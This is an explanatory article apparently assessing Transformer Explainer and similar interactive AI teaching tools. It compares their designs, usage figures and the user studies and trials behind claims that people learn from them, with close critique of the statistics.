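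In the second version, the team added navigation between blocks and heads, the top-k and top-p controls and the step-by-step probability view. A study with 145 people then found that some participants did not know where to look first. The extra features may have made this worse.

The team responded with a guided walkthrough on a text card with 20 short pages. It starts by explaining that the model generates one token at a time, then follows the data through embedding, attention, the MLP and the output. Each page highlights the relevant part of the diagram in yellow and suggests something to click or change. Visitors can also click on a part of the diagram to open the page about it. The team tested this version with 90 people in a second study.

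The revisions took more than a year. GAN Lab also needed revisions after pilot users struggled with its list of hyperparameters. In both cases, the team had a working live model early and spent much of its later effort helping people navigate it.

### How it compares with other Transformer tools

Brendan Bycroft's *LLM Visualization* draws a GPT model in 3D and shows the individual numbers inside it. Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) explains that the animated model, nano-gpt, has about 85,000 parameters and sorts six letters alphabetically. Bycroft wanted people to see the whole computation at once, and added static drawings of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to show their scale.

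Cho and colleagues criticize the page for presenting all its detail together and for fixing the prompt and output. Both descriptions are fair, but a programmer who wants to know exactly what gets multiplied by what benefits from seeing everything at once. The page's example of sorting letters is much less useful to someone curious about chatbots than an example of completing a sentence would be.

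*TransforLearn*, which Gao, Shao and colleagues published in 2023, is a closer rival. It uses the original Transformer design, with one set of blocks for an English sentence and another for its Chinese translation. Users can step through the translation word by word and open each operation. Cho and colleagues say that the tool's boxes and simple lines do not show a token's continuous path through the model. They also include it among the tools they criticize for using fixed prompts and neglecting sampling settings.

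TransforLearn's users type their own sentences, so the complaint about fixed prompts does not apply to it. It also shows how softmax produces the probability of each translated word, though Gao and colleagues describe no temperature or top-k control. It has separate views for layer normalization and the MLP, which are less prominent in Transformer Explainer. Gao and colleagues admit that displaying raw embeddings and operations made the tool somewhat less able to connect the input text with the model's decisions.

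Cho and colleagues made these comparisons themselves, and their user studies tested Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video, not against either rival tool. Outsiders may see less difference between the tools. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) groups Transformer Explainer and Bycroft's page together as tools for technical audiences who want the details of the architecture. Kasner and Dušek were setting these tools apart from their own web application, which is for non-technical audiences and, unlike Transformer Explainer, includes a view of how a language model learns from data.

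### What the trained model has learned

A visitor who types "the sky is" can find an attention head in which "is" gives a large weight to "sky." The diagram shows the model's architecture, which would look the same if every parameter were random. It doesn't show what that head contributes, or where GPT-2's parameters store the connection between "sky" and "blue."

Researchers study the learned part with other methods. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate them. The substitute's units, called *features*, often correspond to recognizable concepts. For a given prompt, the researchers traced how features influenced one another and the output, and drew these influences as an *attribution graph*. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software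 for making these graphs and a website for exploring them, but cautioned that the graphs show only part of a model's steps. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that handles both images and text.

Transformer Explainer shows attention well, but attribution graphs are weak at explaining it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the effects calculated for these graphs leave out the features' influence on attention patterns. A graph might show how features for "sky" lead to "blue," but not why the attention weight is 0.67. The two would complement each other, but attribution graphs are hard to read. The 2026 work kept up to 7,500 features per graph, and researchers often have to prune such graphs further before displaying them.

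*PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, identifies no teaching tool that combines live calculation, the learner's own input and a model of the size researchers study, and attributes this to the limits of the browser. Transformer Explainer offers the first two but uses a smaller model. Browsers are now less limited and can run image models with about 4 billion parameters, but a bigger download would shut out some visitors. Long prompts are also a problem, because an attention grid has 9 cells for 3 tokens and 10,000 for 100.

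### GPT-2 as a stand-in for a chatbot

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 after training it only to predict the next token in text from the web. When given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. Companies that build assistants start with a model trained in roughly this way, then train it further using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its responses and tasks that a computer can check. For agents, they also train it to use tools over many steps.

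Current assistants still generate text one token at a time, but this later training has changed the probabilities, which now reflect what training rewarded as well as what people tend to write. Transformer Explainer therefore can't show why a chatbot refuses a request, flatters its user or works through a problem before answering. Many newer models also encode position differently and split each MLP into several parts, only a few of which run for any one token.

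Cho and colleagues defend using GPT-2 because it is familiar, fast and similar in architecture to GPT-3 and GPT-4. They leave larger models and more advanced behavior, such as learning from examples in the prompt, for learners to explore once they have the foundation. This is a good argument as far as architecture is concerned, because attention and sampling still matter in current models, and someone who doesn't know what a logit is would struggle to understand how further training changes it.

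It doesn't address the missing training, which needs a different demonstration. The page could give the same question to two versions of a small model, one from before it was trained as an assistant and one from after, and let visitors compare the probabilities. The existing display would need few changes.

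## Who uses the explainers, and do they learn from them?

Hundreds of thousands of people have opened the explainers, and Chau's group has run user studies on all three. People clearly like the tools. There is less evidence that people learn more from them than from other material, and most of it comes from one trial with 90 participants.

### How far the tools have spread

Kahng and Chau report in *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?* that GAN Lab had more than 70,000 users in its first year and 130,000 by July 2020. The 2024 paper on Diffusion Explainer reports 10,300 users. Transformer Explainer has the largest count by far. Georgia Tech reported 150,000 users in its first three months and more than 563,000 by the end of March 2026. That works out to about 25,000 new users a month after the first three months, half the early rate.

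GAN Lab's figure comes from Google Analytics, which usually counts browsers rather than people, so a student who visits on a phone and a laptop counts twice. The figure also includes visitors who left without using the tool.

Some students use the explainers in their courses. Georgia Tech's graduate deep learning course has used GAN Lab. Cho and colleagues write that undergraduate and graduate courses at leading universities around the world have adopted Transformer Explainer, though they don't name any. Some instructors told the researchers that they liked being able to use it with large classes without worrying about servers. Because the code is open source, other people have released versions in several languages and begun adapting the tool to other models.

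People outside the group have praised Transformer Explainer. In August 2024 Willison linked to it in a short post and called it "a very neat interactive visualization". It also won the best poster award at VIS 2024, which Georgia Tech presents as a sign that it teaches effectively. But the award came more than a year before the paper with the controlled study, so it is evidence that visualization researchers liked the design, not that anyone learned from it.

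### What visitors to GAN Lab do

Kahng and Chau analyzed 20 weeks of clicks on GAN Lab, from July to December 2019, to see whether people who found it on the web used its features. They left out visitors in European time zones for research-ethics reasons. In that time, 6,828 people clicked at least once, 2,813 at least 10 times, 1,239 at least 25 times and 183 more than 100 times.

The logs leave out everyone who never clicked, but visitor counts allow a rough estimate of the share who did. GAN Lab gained about 60,000 users between its first anniversary and July 2020, or around 28,000 per 20 weeks. Even allowing for Europeans, who are missing from the logs, probably only a minority of visitors clicked on anything, and about one in 20 clicked 25 times.

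Kahng and Chau then looked at what those 1,239 heavier users did:

| Action | Share of the 1,239 |
|---|---|
| Trained a model on another preset pattern | 88% |
| Read the instructions | 65% |
| Drew a pattern and trained a model on it | 56% |
| Changed a hyperparameter during training | 27% |
| Used slow motion | 26% |
| Trained only one of the two networks | 22% |

Only about a quarter of the keenest visitors used the features that best explain how the generator and discriminator interact. Changing the data was much more popular. Kahng and Chau suggest this is because novices are more familiar with data than with the settings of a particular model, and they advise designers to let people use their own data, as Transformer Explainer does with its text box. They also noticed people leaving while larger models were still training.

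The same paper describes an observational study of six people. Five were Ph.D. students who had taken a deep learning course, and the sixth was an undergraduate with research experience. After a five-minute introduction to GANs and a five-minute tutorial on the tool, they explored the tool over a video call while thinking aloud, then rated it on a 7-point scale. They gave it 6.5 for helping them understand what a GAN consists of and 5.5, the lowest of the 12 ratings, for helping them understand the generator. One participant thought the tool explained GANs better than their professor had.

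GAN Lab's makers had technical users in mind, so the sample makes some sense, but it is weak evidence about the general public. Even in this group, those who knew less about GANs needed more guidance, and some weren't sure what to try. Kahng and Chau suggested adding step-by-step exercises. Transformer Explainer nevertheless launched without its guided walkthrough.

Neither study tested what people had learned, which Kahng and Chau say is hard to do. A researcher can test someone's understanding of a simple algorithm by asking what its next step will be, but such questions may not suit complex models that involve chance. Kahng and Chau proposed also measuring engagement, reasoning that people who spend more time and effort on a tool are likely to learn more from it.

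### Which resource people prefer

The Diffusion Explainer team recruited 56 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. To qualify, they had to be interested in AI image generators and rate their knowledge of AI no higher than 3 out of 5, where 3 meant an occasional user of AI tools. Each person used Diffusion Explainer and read a blog post on Stable Diffusion that ranked near the top of Google's results. Half started with the tool and the rest with the blog post.

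Of the 56 participants, 44 preferred Diffusion Explainer to the blog post. Participants also rated how well each resource had taught them particular topics, on a 5-point scale. Diffusion Explainer scored 4.29 for the guidance scale against the blog post's 2.91, and 4.25 against 2.88 for the random seed. The gap was smaller for how the prompt guides the image, at 4.18 against 3.55. The two largest gaps are for settings that visitors can change in Diffusion Explainer. The blog post goes deeper into the UNet and training, which the tool leaves out, so the result depends partly on which topics the team asked about.

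These ratings measure how much people felt they had learned. Participants also answered three questions after using each resource, but only to prove they had used it. A person could correctly answer one of them, about which guidance scale values Diffusion Explainer offers, without knowing what guidance does.

Cho and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 145 people, and 74% preferred an earlier version of Transformer Explainer to a blog post. Comparisons like these tend to favor the newer resource, because people who try both can often guess which one the researchers made. They are still useful to designers, because people on the open web can leave at any time and won't learn much from a tool they dislike.

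### The 2026 trial

The later trial of Transformer Explainer is much better evidence, because it included a quiz and each participant saw only one resource. Cho and colleagues randomly assigned people to the tool, an illustrated blog post on GPT-2, or videos on Transformers by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel on YouTube. They cut parts of the blog post and videos that were not relevant to the lesson. The final sample had 90 people, 30 in each group.

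The participants, again from Prolific, had to be interested in how AI generates text and to rate their familiarity with generative AI no higher than "Aware but don't understand." More than half had a bachelor's or master's degree as their highest qualification, and 30% came from computer science or information technology, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They could study for up to 45 minutes before taking a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions on six topics, from how the model generates text to what top-k and temperature do.

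Tool users got 73.3% of the questions right, or about five out of seven, and scored significantly higher than both other groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). A p-value is the chance of seeing a lead at least this large if the resources were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In groups of 30, a p-value of 0.021 would typically mean a lead of about one question out of seven.

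People who watched the videos rated their own understanding about as highly as tool users did, but scored lower. One viewer who gave a self-rating of 4 out of 5 said they had largely forgotten the details by the time of the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding, and that experimenting with a model may help people notice what they don't know. This is plausible, but their evidence is a comparison of group averages, and they don't report whether individual tool users judged their own scores more accurately.

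The results were less consistent by topic. Tool users scored significantly higher than the video group on the overall architecture, and than the blog group on output probabilities and sampling. Their advantage over both groups on attention narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). They did not significantly outperform both groups on any topic, which is unsurprising because each topic had only one or two questions.

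### How well the result holds up

Cho and colleagues used *one-sided* tests, which ask only whether the tool did better and not whether it did worse. This roughly halves the p-values. They describe the comparisons as planned but mention no preregistration, a public record of the analysis made before collecting the data. Doubling the published figures gives the approximate results of the more usual two-sided test:

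| Measure | Tool compared with | Published p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | Blog | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| Quiz score | Video | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| Quiz, output probabilities | Blog | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Quiz, architecture | Video | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Self-rated understanding | Blog | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Learning experience | Blog | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| Learning experience | Video | 0.033 | 0.066 |
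| Confidence in explaining Transformers | Video | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| Mental demand | Blog | 0.044 | 0.088 |

The main quiz result survives, though not by much. Several of the secondary results do not.

A bigger concern is that the team excluded 38 of the original 128 participants after they had used their assigned resource. Some had failed simple questions about it, while others had rushed the quiz or spent five minutes or less on the material. Random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start, so excluding people later can bias the result, even if it's reasonable to remove those who didn't do the task, especially in a paid online study. If a dense blog post led more people to give up than the tool did, the remaining blog readers would be unusually persistent, and the tool's advantage would look smaller than it was. The advantage could also look larger than it was, because each group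 answered different screening questions. Cho and colleagues don't report how many people they removed from each group or what the result is with everyone included.

The quiz also suits the tool rather well. Its six topics follow nearly the same order as the tool's guided walkthrough, and the three instructors who advised the team, two of them co-authors, helped choose the topics and review the questions. This doesn't make the test unfair, since all three resources covered the material, but a quiz written by someone with no connection to the tool would be more convincing.

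Tool users did comparatively badly on the MLP, the only topic without interactive elements of its own, and Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that interaction drives learning. But visitors can also open an interactive view of embeddings, and the team reports no significant advantage for tool users on that topic. Tool users may have done worse on the MLP because it is harder to understand.

In written comments, 26 of the 30 tool users named interactivity as one of the most helpful features, but when they rated individual features, the guided walkthrough came first. The walkthrough asks people to click on things, but it is also clear text written for beginners. The trial can't separate the benefit of good written guidance from that of a live model. Comparing the full tool with a version that pairs the same walkthrough with static pictures would help.

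The paper is also inconsistent about how mentally demanding the tool is. Cho and colleagues first write that tool users reported significantly less mental demand than blog readers and a level "comparable" to that of video viewers, but later write that it was lower than in both groups. The average was probably lower than for video viewers, but not significantly so. Even tool users, who scored highest of the three groups, averaged only 3.07 out of 5 when asked whether they could follow the explanations without much confusion.

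Cho and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They gave the quiz right after the lesson, so it didn't measure what people remember weeks later or can apply elsewhere, and it left out the detailed mathematics. They compared the tool with only one blog post and one set of videos. Sessions were also capped, whereas people learning on their own can take breaks and come back. They suggest having machine learning students compare the tool with lectures or textbooks, which would also better test its value in university courses.

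### Evidence from outside the group

*Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) is a larger, preregistered study of four interactive articles from Google's PAIR team. One of its four authors works at Google, but none belongs to Chau's group. The 605 participants read an interactive article, a PDF of the same tutorial without the interactive parts, or no tutorial, with about 200 in each group. Before and after, they answered questions about realistic situations, such as a company using AI to screen résumés.

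People who used the interactive articles improved on most topics. Some people who had read nothing also improved, perhaps because the first round of questions made them think. After adjusting for earlier scores, Zhao and colleagues found that the interactive group did not do significantly better than the PDF group (p = 0.642) or even the group with no tutorial (p = 0.127). On topics other than the one it had studied, the interactive group did outscore the no-tutorial group, but not the PDF group. Zhao and colleagues conclude that interactive simulations "effectively enhance AI literacy," which overstates what these comparisons show.

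The article on language models had the least encouraging results. Some scores fell in all three groups, but people who used the interactive version rated their general AI literacy higher afterward, up from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5. An interactive page, like a video, can evidently raise confidence without raising scores.

Zhao and colleagues also logged what people did on the pages. The amount people clicked and scrolled was mostly a poor predictor of how much they improved, with a few exceptions. In the article on fairness, for example, people who did more of the activities about identifying a problem tended to improve more (r = 0.36, a moderate correlation). The overall result weakens Kahng and Chau's case for treating engagement as a sign of learning, and it suggests that Transformer Explainer's 563,000 users are weak evidence that people learn from it.

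These findings don't contradict the 2026 trial. The PAIR articles teach people to recognize problems such as biased data, whereas Transformer Explainer teaches the parts of a model, and a quiz on those parts is closer to what people have just seen on the screen. Two questions per topic is also a coarse measure. But the PDF in Zhao's study isolated the effect of interactivity better, because it kept the same explanations, and the advantage over it nearly disappeared. The Transformer Explainer result is therefore better evidence for that tool than for interactive teaching in general.

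### Trust and sentience

None of these studies tested the public benefits that Cho and Karpekov describe, such as more caution about a chatbot's answers. The 2026 quiz included a question about how a Transformer generates text, but the team reports no significant advantage for the tool on that question. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that someone had become more careful, since many people know how advertising works and still buy things because of it.

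The samples are also a problem here. The argument is about people who treat a chatbot as a friend or an oracle, and Cho's example was teenagers. The Prolific participants were adults who had already said they wanted to learn how generative AI works, an interest that people who treat a chatbot that way may not share.

Nor did anyone ask participants whether they thought chatbots were sentient, a question that a lesson on the arithmetic can't settle anyway.

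Trust in chatbots would be easier to study. Researchers could randomly assign people to Transformer Explainer or an unrelated lesson, then show them a mix of correct and incorrect chatbot answers to factual questions and record how often they accept the incorrect ones. They would also need to check whether people who used the tool rejected more of the correct answers.
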